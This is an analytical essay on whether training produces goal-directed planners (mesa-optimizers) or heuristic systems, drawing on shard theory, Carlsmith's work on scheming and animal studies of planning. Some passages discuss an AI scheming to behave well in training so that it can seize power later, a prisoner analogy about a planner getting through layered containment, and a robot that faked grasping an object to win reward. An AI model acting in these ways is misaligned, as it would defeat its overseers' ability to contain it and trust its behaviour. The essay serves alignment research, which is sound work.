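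Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on long computations to favour heuristics worked out during training, much as Keramati and colleagues' simulated rat stops planning when it would miss too much food by thinking longer. Memory helps search, because a system that can save intermediate results can spread a long computation over many steps. People likewise showed almost no sign of planning in the two-step task when they had to use their memory to hold numbers in mind. In 2019 these considerations mostly favoured heuristics, since developers used far more computation to train a system than to run it. Since then, language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have gained both more time to compute and a form of memory.

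Another condition, which has no counterpart in the rat experiments, is having to predict people. A system that does this must reason about how people pursue goals, and it might use the same mechanisms to pursue its own. This argument is speculative, but it is stronger for language models, which learn from text that people wrote, than for a system that learns to play a video game.

Finally, gradient descent must be able to reach a planner through small improvements. If a partial planner performs no better than no planner, training may settle on good heuristics instead. Larger networks, and networks capable of a wider range of computations, should have more routes to a planner. Evolution also worked in small steps, since every intermediate animal had to survive, so humans are some evidence that such a route can exist.

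Nothing on the list corresponds directly to the effect of stakes on people's planning. The nearest equivalent would be to raise a system's reward relative to a penalty on its computing time. The list does suggest that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general system, or by programming the search by hand, so that a learned search would improve the network's performance less.

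### Whether people fit the definition

Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer in the argument from evolution. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett (2019) objected that humans hardly fit the definition, because most of the optimization they do is implicit.

The objection depends on how strictly "optimizer" is defined. The paper defines it by mechanism, as Hubinger confirmed in a 2021 interview with AXRP. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is looser and treats a system as having a goal if assuming so is a good way to predict what it does. Barnett accepts that people look like optimizers from the outside but thinks the description fails once one examines how they decide.

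A commenter on the post offered the attackers of 11 September 2001 as a counterexample, since they must have searched through possible plans for one that served their aim. Barnett allowed that a terrorist organisation might deliberate in that way, as would anyone who listed options and their costs in a spreadsheet and picked the cheapest. But the objection concerned ordinary activity, such as walking around, looking for food, talking to people and doing a job. Barnett thinks the brain considers at most three or four alternatives for each such action, so the heuristics that suggested them have already done most of the selecting. Barnett also doubts that the brain compares these few against an explicit objective.

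The commenter replied that the brain might store its objective in the connections of some neural network, and asked why that should not count as explicit. Barnett answered that an objective is explicit only if someone could easily extract it, and that extracting a consistent one from a human brain would be very difficult.

The definition requires both a search and an explicit objective, and the experiments on human planning give much better evidence of a search than of an objective. People in the task with six boxes searched through sequences of moves, but the experimenters gave them the objective. Outside the laboratory, people's wants change with hunger, mood and company, and devaluation experiments don't show that all of a person's actions serve one objective.

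*Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* describes people as partial, local optimizers, which fits this evidence better. Their optimization is partial because they search only some of the time and otherwise follow learned heuristics. It is local because each search serves a particular goal, such as planning a trip from London to Edinburgh. The essay predicts that any intelligent system in the real world will work this way, since a full search over possible actions would take far too much computation.

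Barnett's second reason for wanting to drop the term was that a system can pursue the wrong goal without searching for anything. His example is a small network that learns to find keys, which it needs to open chests containing its reward. It could do this by following the wall until a key comes into view and then moving towards it. In a place with many keys and few chests, it might go on collecting keys it had no use for. An observer would say that the network wanted keys, although it was only applying a rule. Barnett preferred "malign generalization", for systems that behave so harmfully in use that their makers would rather they had failed completely.

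One of the paper's co-authors largely agreed in the comments. This co-author was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that any goals a trained system has will generally differ from the reward that shaped it. Another commenter feared that readers would worry only about systems with an explicit search, world model and objective, and so neglect systems that pursue the wrong goal by messier means.

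These concessions make the argument from humans easier to defend, because people undoubtedly have goals other than reproductive success. They also make it less useful against the heuristic-policy objection. The argument was meant to show that training can produce an internal search, but the description "pursues a goal in some sense" also fits the key-collecting network.

### Three prisoners

Another commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argued that it hardly matters if people rely on heuristics most of the time. The comment describes an architect designing a prison for three people. Alice cares only about escaping, and eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as that helps. Carol reads, works and socialises, and has no plans to escape, although she would walk out if she found an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour on his escape. He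 watches guards and explores the grounds at odd moments for about thirty minutes, and thinks hard for thirty minutes before going to sleep.

Bob does the same things as Carol for the same reasons 96 per cent of the time, so his personality is much closer to hers, but as a security risk he is much closer to Alice. The commenter imagines five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable. Together they would contain Carol with 99.999 per cent certainty, but Alice or Bob would arrange for all five to fail at once.

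The figure for Carol comes from multiplying the five chances of failure:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

This is correct only if the layers fail independently. If a fire alarm unlocks every door and goes off on one night in a thousand, Carol has at least a 0.001 chance of finding the way open on a given night without any planning. That is a hundred times the calculated figure.

Even without any such accident, a planner can get through all the layers much sooner than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose each layer does fail independently on one night in ten, and once Bob has got past a layer he can do it again, for example because he has copied a key. He no longer needs all five layers to fail on the same night, so even if he works on one at a time, he will get through in 50 nights on average. Someone who merely tried the doors every night would wait 100,000 nights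 on average, or about 270 years.

Bob's short hours matter much less. If a workable plan takes 480 hours, Alice finishes it in a month at 16 hours a day, and Bob finishes it in 16 months at one hour a day. The commenter therefore thinks the important question about an AI system is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of its behaviour, even if habit explains the rest.

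This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a system is safe because it consists mostly of heuristics. But the example assumes that Bob wants to escape without explaining why. His wish also has to last, because he gathers information during the day to use at night and adds to the same plan for months. If he wanted to leave only when he happened to pass the gate, he might never get further than Carol. People whose optimization is local, in the sense of *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World*, keep up some projects for years, so local goals need not be brief. A brief goal could also be enough if the barrier were weak and stood in the way of the task at hand. The example moves the disagreement from how often a system plans to what it plans for and how long it keeps the same aim.

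It also affects the choice of remedy. Someone who took the 2019 definition literally might look inside a network for its objective, to check that the objective was acceptable. Barnett pointed out that this is much harder if the network has no clean, explicit objective. Bob presumably has none either, since his wish to escape is one motive among many and has little influence on what he does for most of the day.

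### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Bob is an example of what Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, called messy goal-directedness. A system with clean goal-directedness keeps its goal separate from its engine for pursuing goals, which includes a world model, instrumental reasoning (working out what would bring a goal about) and other skills. Replacing the goal would redirect the engine without otherwise changing it. In a messy system, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and what the system wants is hard to separate from what it believes or can do.

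Carlsmith connects this with a difference in how well behaviour survives a change of circumstances. A "sphex-ish" system seems to pursue a goal but stops promoting it if its surroundings change slightly. The term comes from a digger wasp famous for repeating its nesting routine when an experimenter interferes. Carlsmith is unsure exactly how to draw either distinction, treats both as matters of degree, and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

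People have a reusable capacity for instrumental reasoning. Given a description of almost any task, a person can work out how to do it and will often do a decent job the first time, so practice with that task cannot explain the ability. But people also do a great deal without such reasoning. Someone who doesn't want a cookie may still reach into the jar out of habit when walking past. A therapist or chief executive relies on trained intuition, and an honest person seldom calculates whether honesty will benefit them that day.

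Carlsmith expects minds with limited resources to keep both explicit reasoning and local heuristics. Explicit reasoning helps a mind that has to cope with many different environments, because it can't have a good rule ready for each, while heuristics help one that has to act fast and efficiently within a narrow range. A trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb for the bond market will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same rules might fail in cryptocurrency. Even very advanced AI systems will have limited resources and experience, so more explicit reasoning would not always improve their performance.

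Keramati and colleagues' account of when a rat should deliberate weighs the same advantages against each other moment by moment, whereas Carlsmith applies them to what training produces. His conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't specify how often a system would reason explicitly. It would fit a system that did so for one decision in a thousand or for half of them.

Advocates of shard theory emphasise the same mixture in people, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Richard Ngo, in *ricraz's Shortform*, proposes connecting heuristics with planning through a hierarchy in which simple heuristics combine into larger units that are more goal-directed at higher levels. He criticises shard theory's advocates for avoiding this possibility by comparing most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat.

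If AI systems are messy in this way, they could still be dangerous, since people are messy and still seek power. But messiness does change some arguments about scheming, Carlsmith's term for behaving well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Training could turn an honest model with a clean system into an equally capable schemer by slightly adjusting its goal. To do the same to a messy model, training might also have to change its tastes, habits and patterns of attention.

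A schemer might also be worse at its work. Carlsmith compares two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate the wages to animal charities, and the other doesn't care about animals and loves the work. The advocate would probably do the job worse, because compassion affects how a person handles animals as well as what they want to achieve. Carlsmith notes exceptions, such as spies who serve for years in governments they despise.

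Scheming may require more explicit reasoning than the training tasks do. A model can learn to be helpful largely through heuristics, but a schemer must be ready to stop helping when helping no longer serves its goals. This is in effect a devaluation test, and a model that can plan within a task would still fail it if its helpfulness had become a habit.

Carlsmith largely assumes that AI will be goal-directed so that he can ask which goals it would have. He also names confusion about goal-directedness as one of the most likely ways the whole alignment debate could be badly mistaken. Humans show that a mind combining habitual and goal-directed control is possible and can be dangerous. Whether training would produce a similar combination in AI depends on how humans came to have theirs.

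### Evolution, gradient descent and a single lifetime

Evolution selected genes that guide how a brain grows and learns, rather than setting the brain's connections directly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and recognise that it weakens their comparison. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, or roughly 30,000 connections per letter. Genes must therefore encode general rules, which puts pressure on evolution to find compact designs, such as a capacity for search. Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, so it has no such funnel and is under less pressure to find compact designs.

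Gradient descent could also make a planner easier to find, because it calculates how each weight should change to improve the score, whereas natural selection acts only on how well whole organisms survive and reproduce. But the same precision should help it find good heuristics, and if those are good enough, a planner would not improve the score any further.

Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, argued in 2023 that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Evolution most directly shaped a learning process and its reward signals, and people acquire their particular values and skills by learning within their lifetimes. On this view, AI training corresponds to a person's upbringing, while evolution is closer to the developers' choice of network design and reward.

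Some have claimed that humans turned against evolution's objective once conditions changed, for example by deciding not to have children. Pope replied that ancient and modern people are the results of separate training runs on different data, not the same people moved to a new environment. A trained AI system in new circumstances is still the same system and keeps what it has learned, so the human case is weak evidence of how it would behave.

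Pope also pointed out that most of what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only the effects on its genes' survival carry over to the next round of selection. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture allowed people to pass on more of what they had learned. Gradient descent already keeps its progress from one step to the next, so on Pope's account an AI system could not make a similar sudden gain by starting to retain learning that was previously lost.

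Critics replied that humans still have the genes for learning and reward that evolution selected in a very different environment, and that contraception shows how badly those genes can now serve reproduction. This supports the limited claim that selecting for a result need not produce a mind that values it. It doesn't show that the gap between what is selected for and what the mind values would be as wide in AI training, where developers can choose the data and correct the system as it learns. Another possible reply is that AI systems also learn after training, from the text in front of them or from notes they have saved. The more they do this, the closer they come to the two levels of learning that Pope regards as special to evolution.

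Learning within one lifetime doesn't guarantee that goals will match reward either. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, applied the 2019 paper's terms to the brain, treating the subcortex (the structures beneath the cortex) as the trainer that supplies reward. A person who fully adopted the trainer's aim would want whatever the subcortex was set up to reward. Byrnes suggests that the closest thing to this might be hedonism, but most people want many things besides pleasure.

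Pope's criticism mainly concerns where goals come from, and it does less to weaken the claim that training can produce planners. Infants do not plan journeys and adults do, so human development also produces planners. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to learning. If learning builds the capacity to plan from general-purpose brain tissue, a human lifetime is a closer precedent for AI training than evolution is. But if genes supply the capacity and learning only gives it material to work on, humans show what a search over brain designs can produce, and are weak evidence about what training can do by adjusting the weights of a network with no built-in capacity to plan.

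The brain evidence is consistent with goal-directed control being either innate or learned. Damage to the same small regions impairs it across rats, which suggests that genes help to determine where it develops. But genes might determine only how those regions connect to the rest of the brain, and the ability itself might be learned. Signs of planning in the two-step task increase gradually from childhood through adolescence, which could reflect either brain maturation or learning. The students who planned more after practising on trials where planning helped had learned when to use an ability they already had.

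Researchers can train a network with no built-in search routine and then check whether it has learned one, but no one can raise a person without the brain that evolution provided.

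## Humans as evidence that learned behaviour stays heuristic, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Pope and Turner introduced shard theory, an attempt to explain how learning within one lifetime turns reflexes into plans. A shard is a set of influences on a person's decisions, formed by similar past rewards and active only in certain situations. Someone might have one shard for juice, another for the company of friends and another for avoiding embarrassment.

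The theory only partly supports the heuristic-policy objection. According to the theory, people's values are built from learned heuristics, but people also learn to plan, and their plans do not all serve a single objective.

### From reflex to plan

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain:

- Genes set out the broad layout of the cortex, but its local connections start out mostly random.
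- The brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong, which gradually builds a world model.
- Simple reward circuits, which genes do specify, strengthen whatever thoughts and actions led to a reward, so that these become more likely in similar situations.

If the cortex starts out this way, genes cannot attach fear directly to the idea of death, because nothing determines in advance which neurons will represent that idea. Genes can only build circuits that respond to simple signals, such as a sweet taste, and responses to anything more complex have to be learned.

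Critics objected that values and personality are partly heritable, as twin studies have found. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although there was little selection pressure to build it in. Genes may therefore affect a trait by changing how well part of the brain learns. On AXRP, Pope guessed that about half the variation in most traits is genetic. For example, genes that make sugar more rewarding could lead a person to value sweets.

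In Pope and Turner's main example, a genetically specified circuit rewards a hungry baby when she tastes sugar. When she happens to get a juice pouch into her mouth, the reward strengthens a rule such as "if a juice pouch is in front of me, reach for it". This rule is only a reflex, and she does nothing if the juice is behind her because she has no way to represent things she cannot see.

As her world model improves, it comes to include objects that are out of sight. One day she knows there is juice behind her and happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, the old reflex takes over, and she gets her sugar. The reward also strengthens turning round, but only when she believes there is juice behind her. That belief can now set off behaviour that previously required seeing the juice.

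By this time she has also learned to predict what her own movements will do. She gets more rewards by following rules such as "if this movement would bring juice into view, make it", and together these rules form a crude planner. Learning also favours sticking to a plan, since a baby who keeps turning from the juice to a friendly adult and back reaches neither.

Several shards now influence the planner at once. Pope and Turner call this bidding. An active juice shard makes the baby more likely to choose plans that her world model predicts will lead to juice. They give no formula for combining bids, but adding them up illustrates the idea. If the juice shard adds 3 points to any plan that ends with juice, and a shard for company adds 2 points to any plan that ends beside an adult, then crawling to the juice scores 3, crawling to the adult scores 2, and getting the adult to bring the juice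 scores 5. If she had just eaten and the pouch were out of sight, the juice shard might add only 1 point, and she would rather crawl to the adult than to the juice, so no fixed score for juice describes both choices.

On this account, a juice shard steers a person toward drinking juice, not toward getting reward. Reward strengthens the rules that were active just before it, and those rules referred to juice. An adult with a strong juice shard might therefore refuse an electrode that directly stimulated the brain's reward circuits, because people with such electrodes would predictably drink less juice.

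Pope and Turner think the theory explains why some people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. Someone who gave fixed weights to sweets and health could walk down the aisle and decide what to buy. Avoiding the aisle makes sense if seeing sweets activates an otherwise inactive shard, and if other shards can plan to prevent that. But a planner with ordinary habits that it cannot fully control would also avoid the aisle, so the older two-controller theories explain this behaviour equally well.

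The theory is also hard to refute. It rules out values with no history of reward behind them, and Pope and Turner give the example of people becoming timid near tall sunflowers. One reader replied that a suitable history, such as pleasant associations with calm places, could explain even that. Another reader asked for falsifiable predictions. Because the theory allows for a very wide range of values, Turner suggested attacking its assumptions instead, for example by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning. Pope and Turner also acknowledged an experiment on pigeons that seemed to contradict their explanation of why people persist with failing projects.

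### The devaluation test applied to shards

A child might have a juice shard that makes her reach whenever she sees a pouch, or one that supports any plan she predicts will yield juice. The two would look much alike in ordinary life, but they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change, as the table shows for a child with no other relevant shards.

| What changes | Shard triggered by the sight of juice | Shard that supports plans for getting juice |
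|---|---|---|
| She learns that the pouch is empty | She still reaches for it | She leaves it alone |
| Someone moves the juice to a cupboard | She does nothing | She opens the cupboard |
| Juice has made her sick | She still reaches for it | She still plans to get juice |

An empty pouch and a closed cupboard change which actions lead to juice. Only the sickness makes the juice itself worthless, as in outcome devaluation, and neither shard responds to it. The planning shard doesn't respond because it formed around juice, and the child still predicts that her plan will yield juice.

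She will stop only if another shard opposes the plan. Suppose a shard for avoiding sickness subtracts 5 points from any plan she predicts will make her ill. The plan to drink juice then scores 3 − 5, or −2, and she drops it. To pass the devaluation test, she needs both an opposing shard and a world model that connects juice with sickness. Without them, she resembles the people who plan carefully for a goal they chose by habit.

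A reader of the 2022 essay suggested a case with no sickness to avoid. Someone who loves cake has surgery that changes their sense of taste, and knows they will no longer like cake. The reader expected the person's cake shard to keep prompting them to eat cake until enough disappointing mouthfuls had weakened it. The stored-value rat likewise keeps pressing for sugar until it has tried the result. Turner had already told this reader that shards are products of past reward, not predictions of future reward, which supports the reader's expectation.

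The full theory's prediction is less extreme, because Pope and Turner allow that people can also have shards for pleasure itself. If the cake shard gives 3 points to eating cake and a pleasure shard gives 2, the surgery lowers the total from 5 to 3 once the person knows about it. They should immediately eat less cake, but not stop unless another option scores higher. The ratio-trained rats of 1983 likewise slowed down without stopping.

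Rats that lack salt are harder for the theory to explain. In an experiment that Pope described on AXRP, researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately went to the sprayer, although it had only ever been unpleasant. This is devaluation in reverse, and based on their reward history alone, the rats should have kept avoiding the sprayer. Turner conceded that the result counts against a version of the theory that relies only on prediction and reinforcement.

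In Pope's explanation, which follows one by Steven Byrnes, genes supply a predictor for the taste of salt, and the rat learns during its life which objects go with that taste. When its body runs short of salt, another built-in circuit makes those objects attractive. Pope compared this to a language model that learns from text labelled as good or bad and later writes differently when a developer changes the label. Neither the rat nor the model would need to search over plans. Going to the sprayer also does not show that the rats expected their approach to produce salt, just as the pigeon's pecking did not show that it expected pecking to produce food.

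### From human values to AI

Pope and Turner deliberately said little about AI in the 2022 essay. They noted that human development is the only process known to produce minds that care about things in the real world and, at least sometimes, about each other. Pope drew a more optimistic conclusion on AXRP, by an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Human values come from simple rewards acting on a general learning process.
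2. Deep learning is a similar process.
3. Similar processes produce similar values if the rewards and experiences are suitable.
4. Developers can therefore hope to train AI systems with good values.

The original essay argues only for the first step, and even there it does not cover how people take values from their culture or revise them through moral reflection. Its authors also say they do not understand how a crude circuit could produce embarrassment about a drunken text message. In 2023 Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, tried to explain the role of culture by proposing that people learn abstract values such as justice mainly through language, and that the brain attaches reward to these concepts afterwards.

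For the second step, Pope pointed out that researchers can predict activity in the brain's language areas from activity inside a language model reading the same text. The brain and language models also both learn mostly by prediction, with some reinforcement. But similar representations of language are only modest evidence of similar values, because two people can understand a sentence the same way and want different things.

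The third step has the least support. Pope argued that values must be robust to differences in experience and hardware, because blind people have much the same values as sighted people, and people who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth behave much like everyone else. But all these people have human reward circuits and grew up among humans, and neither is true of an AI system. Byrnes similarly objected that sociopaths grow up in the same societies as other people without acquiring the usual concern for others. This suggests that innate rewards matter a great deal, and Byrnes added that nobody knows exactly what those rewards are.

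Another reader suggested that people learn to cooperate because others of similar power correct them, which would not happen to a much more powerful AI. Turner answered that the rewards matter, not who is stronger, and that developers completely control an AI system's rewards. The reader then raised the problem of rewards based on mistaken human judgements. In one known case, a robot learned to hold its gripper in front of the camera, which made it appear to have picked up an object. Turner replied that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the behaviour, and that these need not involve an intention to deceive. That is a fair point about deception, but the robot still learned the wrong task even though its developers controlled the reward.

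The heuristic-policy objection rests only on the claim that training will not produce a system that pursues one goal in all circumstances, so it does not depend on this optimism. One reader of the 2022 essay drew that conclusion and expected an AI trained in a narrow range of situations to have several conflicting shards in very different ones. Such a system could still have bad values, and a system with good values could pursue them single-mindedly, so the two conclusions need separate arguments.

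### Pseudo-agents

Grace argues the sceptical side but agrees with Carlsmith that a system as messy as a person could be dangerous. A utility maximiser always takes the action that, given its beliefs, scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pursues a goal without meeting that standard. No physical system could do all the computation that maximising requires, so every real goal-directed system, including every person, is at best a pseudo-agent.

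Pseudo-agents differ enormously in how much they will do to achieve an outcome. Grace illustrates this with a scale that starts with a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A slightly better one also opens and closes the windows. A system far along the scale upgrades the house, pays for research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along this scale but seem "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming".

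The systems that Grace finds reassuring are less goal-directed than people. These "weak pseudo-agents" make an outcome much more likely, but they don't look for new ways to achieve it or change themselves to pursue it more consistently. One example is the house-tidying machine made of reflexes, which would have no tendency to become more coherent unless some of its reflexes led it to think about improving itself. Shard theory describes people, who do look for new ways to get what they want, so evidence that AI resembles people would not show that AI is a weak pseudo-agent.

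Grace's reasons for expecting weak pseudo-agents are mainly economic. Customers want a system that can work out how to achieve an objective so that they don't have to. But if a system that maximises too hard often produces results they did not intend, they will accept a less single-minded one, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unexpected ways. Grace imagines systems that forecast business trends and make strategic plans for Walmart, but would never try to manipulate everyone's brains to raise the company's profits. Grace recognises that the argument is weaker where the harm falls on others, because customers may then buy more goal-directedness than is good for society.

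### Whether planning takes over from heuristics

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2022 that even if training first produces a mixture of heuristics and planning, the planner might later take control. In this account, a general planner starts with little information about the heuristics around it, which influence behaviour without making their purpose explicit. The planner then infers their purpose by studying them.

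Suppose a crunching sound in a forest at night makes someone alert, though they don't know why. After an animal attacks them, they realise that the sound was a warning. They can now do things the reflex alone didn't allow, such as avoiding a campsite beside a noisy waterfall, where they couldn't hear it, teaching their child to listen for crunching, or watching for movement in tall grass. Ruthenis expects this process to continue, so that avoiding ambushes becomes part of a more general goal of avoiding death, which the mind combines with goals such as making loved ones happy, until a single goal governs everything.

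Ruthenis also thinks that training favours this result. A planner that pursued the training reward directly could invent whatever heuristics it needed and replace them when circumstances changed. It would keep many heuristics for speed, but they would be subordinate to the planner. Because training cannot easily write the reward into the planner as a goal, Ruthenis expects the planner to assemble its goal from the heuristics, and that goal to differ slightly from the reward.

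Turner saw no reason for the heuristics to lose control. According to shard theory, the planner exists because heuristics that used it earned more reward, so the heuristics direct it from the start. The same disagreement arose in comments on LawrenceC's summary of the theory. One reader suspected that a more agentic part of the mind would win out and make the shards obsolete. Another answered that the planner, the process that evaluates plans and the policy that carries them out are all made of shards.

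This answer explains where the planner comes from, but not what it will do. A search routine built from many heuristics could still judge every plan by the same standard. Ruthenis's argument also has a gap, because working out why a noise is alarming makes a person better at avoiding attacks but doesn't require them to combine that aim with everything else they care about.

Removing inconsistencies one at a time may not produce a single goal either. Grace imagines someone who prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. They notice a conflict between oranges and pears and decide to value those equally. They now value bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefer apples to bananas and pears to apples, so their preferences still run in a circle. Grace suspects such failures are less common than improvements, but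 doesn't know.

Pope once expected shards to bargain with each other until the whole mind behaved like a utility maximiser. On AXRP he said he now thinks this would take too much computation. Each shard matters only in some situations, so reaching a fair bargain would require predicting which situations will arise and how much each shard should count in them. Twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish more than a million situations. Pope also expects any objective that summed up a person's values to be extremely complicated. But a complicated objective could still give someone a reason to acquire power, since money and influence help with most aims.

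The interviewer, Daniel Filan, offered a human counterexample to the idea that abstract reasoning has little influence on simple choices. Filan is a vegan and rejects the meat dishes on a menu on principle, not because they taste bad. Pope thought this was unusual, and suggested that people learn to prefer consistent beliefs, which leads some of them to extend moral concern to animals. Filan's case shows that a reflective principle can control a routine choice, but not that such principles will come to control most routine choices.

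Millidge noted that many people, when asked, want explicit plans to govern more of their behaviour and instinct less, and treated this as weak evidence that planning might expand. Another commenter guessed that many people would rather be more spontaneous. Byrnes suspected that such wishes come mostly from a drive for social status. Someone may enjoy the thought of studying Swahili, and so keep intending to do it, but dislike the work and never start.

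*Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay by Scott Alexander, proposes that training could produce this kind of conflict in an AI system. Gradient descent would first produce reflexes and later add a planning module. At first the module would be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system would usually rely on the reflexes. With more training it should learn to use the module more, but until then it might show weakness of will. Alexander offers the account only as a best guess about how willpower works.

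Alternatively, the planner may change which habits a person has without making their behaviour any less habitual. Kaj Sotala described this before shard theory appeared, in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, which treats the mind as a group of subagents that compete to control behaviour. In one example, a person who looks at their phone whenever they are bored wants to let their mind wander instead. At first the old habit usually wins. When the person notices it starting, a goal-directed subagent can support mind-wandering, and if mind-wandering turns out to be more pleasant, reward strengthens it. Eventually the new response wins without any help, and the person's reaction to boredom is as habitual as before.

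In a summary, LawrenceC had distinguished shard theory from subagent models, arguing that shards do not do their own planning. Sotala replied that this model already included habitual subagents, which mostly carry out strategies that reward has strengthened. LawrenceC agreed that it was closer to shard theory than to most subagent models, but found the term "habitual subagent" odd because "agent" suggests a goal. Sotala had come to prefer "subsystems" or "parts".

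Sotala also described how habits of thought could imitate planning. If a person's anger has often led to harm, reward may strengthen a rule that produces confusion whenever anger begins. No part of the person has searched for a way to prevent anger, but an observer might conclude that some part wanted to and found a clever one. Akam and colleagues had already found that rules can imitate planning in the two-step task.

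### Goals that people set for themselves

Seth Herd, a co-author of O'Reilly and colleagues' continuum model, argued in 2024 that shard theory describes simple trained agents better than it describes people. Such agents may be little more than collections of learned habits, but people also choose explicit goals and hold them in mind while they work out what to do. Herd expects general AI to need the same ability.

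A year earlier, Herd had distinguished three ways learned values can steer behaviour. All three involve a critic, a part of the system that learns to estimate how good a situation is.

In the simplest case, the critic only helps with training. It rewards actions that lead to promising situations, and the system later repeats those actions without using any forecast. Herd identifies this with habit and gives the example of opening the fridge when walking past it, even when not hungry. With enough experience, a person can learn not to open it when full, because fullness becomes one of the cues. This resembles the rat that stores separate values for pressing a lever when hungry and when full.

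The critic can also evaluate predicted outcomes at the moment of choice, as when a chess player looks a few moves ahead. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, chooses its moves this way. Herd thinks people make some other decisions similarly, searching only a short way ahead and using dopamine signals to decide which options are worth pursuing.

Finally, a person can choose a goal, such as buying a snack or starting a business, and let it guide many later decisions. They can work backwards from the goal and divide it into smaller goals. Herd pointed out that agents built from language models do this when a program prompts the model for a plan and then has it carry out each step. These agents achieved little in 2023 but have become far more capable since.

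A person with an explicit goal can still fail a devaluation test, as can a person who chose their goal by habit. Someone who sets out to buy a snack and loses their appetite on the way may keep walking to the shop until something makes them reconsider.

Herd partly overlooks the learned planner that Pope and Turner already include in shard theory. On AXRP, Pope added that shards can respond to a person's own thoughts. For instance, a shard might activate when someone notices they are thinking rudely and steer them towards politer thoughts. The remaining disagreement is about whether people choose explicit goals through a distinct process or through more shards of the same kind.

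Herd also disputed Pope and Turner's claim that learned minds pursue things like juice rather than reward itself. Herd argued that this may hold for a system that never thinks about why it gets rewards, but a more reflective one could work out what its rewards depend on and start to pursue them directly. LawrenceC made the related argument that as training covers more kinds of task, fewer substitutes for reward will match it perfectly, so training should increasingly favour systems that aim at reward.

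A commenter replied that training can only strengthen behaviour that actually occurs. Suppose a glitch in the computer game StarCraft gave a million extra points for one exact sequence of 300 actions. A program that never stumbled on the sequence would never learn to use it. The commenter guessed that there was a 2 to 5 per cent chance that AI agents would base their decisions mainly on something very close to reward, but about a 60 per cent chance that they would value reward for its own sake to some extent, as the commenter believed people do.

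### What counts as model-based in the brain

Millidge and Byrnes agreed on much of this picture but used its central terms differently. In Millidge's account, the basal ganglia are model-free learners, while the prefrontal cortex learns to plan using a world model supplied by other parts of the cortex. Millidge compared the prefrontal cortex to a small program that learns to prompt a language model through a long problem. Planning this way is slow because each step takes another pass through the brain.

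Byrnes preferred to call the whole brain model-based, because the basal ganglia work together with the cortex and its model. Millidge replied that a system is model-based only if it simulates possible futures when it chooses an action, which the basal ganglia do not do. Another participant pointed out that a model can also help train a policy that later runs without it, as with the rat that rehearses lever presses overnight.

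Byrnes concluded that the disagreement was only about words. He and Millidge both thought that the brain has no built-in procedure for simulating the future one step at a time, and that people can learn to do so. If they are right, the comparison between a human lifetime and AI training is stronger. Neither offered direct evidence that human planning develops this way, and Millidge described the wider theory as speculative.

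A commenter questioned whether such details matter for safety. If a trader beats the market or a grandmaster beats an opponent, it makes little difference to the loser whether the winner searched through options or recognised a familiar pattern. Millidge had denied only that people's brains work like utility maximisers, not that people pursue outcomes effectively.

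## Planning found in networks trained without a planner, 2018 to 2026

Millidge and Byrnes could only guess that people learn how to plan. In neural networks, researchers can test whether training alone produces planning by using model-free reinforcement learning to train a network with no built-in planner.

Whether networks trained without a planner learn to plan matters to the heuristic-policy objection because model-free training closely resembles habit formation. It strengthens whatever led to reward, much as Thorndike's law of effect describes. This resemblance doesn't mean the trained network will have only habits, because "model-free" describes how training changes the network's weights and doesn't limit what the network can compute with them afterwards.

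### Slow weights and fast activity

Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) trained a recurrent network, which has a short-term memory because it carries activity from one step to the next. At each step, the network received a description of its situation, its last action and the reward that followed.

During training, reward prediction errors slowly adjusted this network's weights over many episodes, each with different chances of reward. The researchers then froze the weights and started new episodes. The network's choices still improved within each episode because its activity kept track of its past choices and rewards. Slow learning in the weights had produced a second, faster way of learning in the activity. In one simulation, the learning rate for the weights was 0.00005. At that rate, a stored value of 0.5 would rise to only 0.500025 after a win. The frozen network adapted at a rate several orders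 of magnitude higher.

With its weights frozen, the network chose as a planner would on the two-step task. When a rare transition led to a win, it tended to switch its first choice on the next trial. A planner's prediction errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's internal prediction errors, while a model-free learner's accounted for almost none. Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that the brain works in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system of its own. If so, model-free training may be partly responsible for model-based control in animals too.

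Experiments in mice give some support for the two speeds of learning. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, mice chose between options whose chances of reward sometimes reversed, and they became better at this over many sessions. To improve from session to session, they needed a certain kind of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Expert mice did not need this change to adjust from trial to trial, but they did need the region to be active. The task did not require planning, so the result supports only the idea of one learning process inside another.

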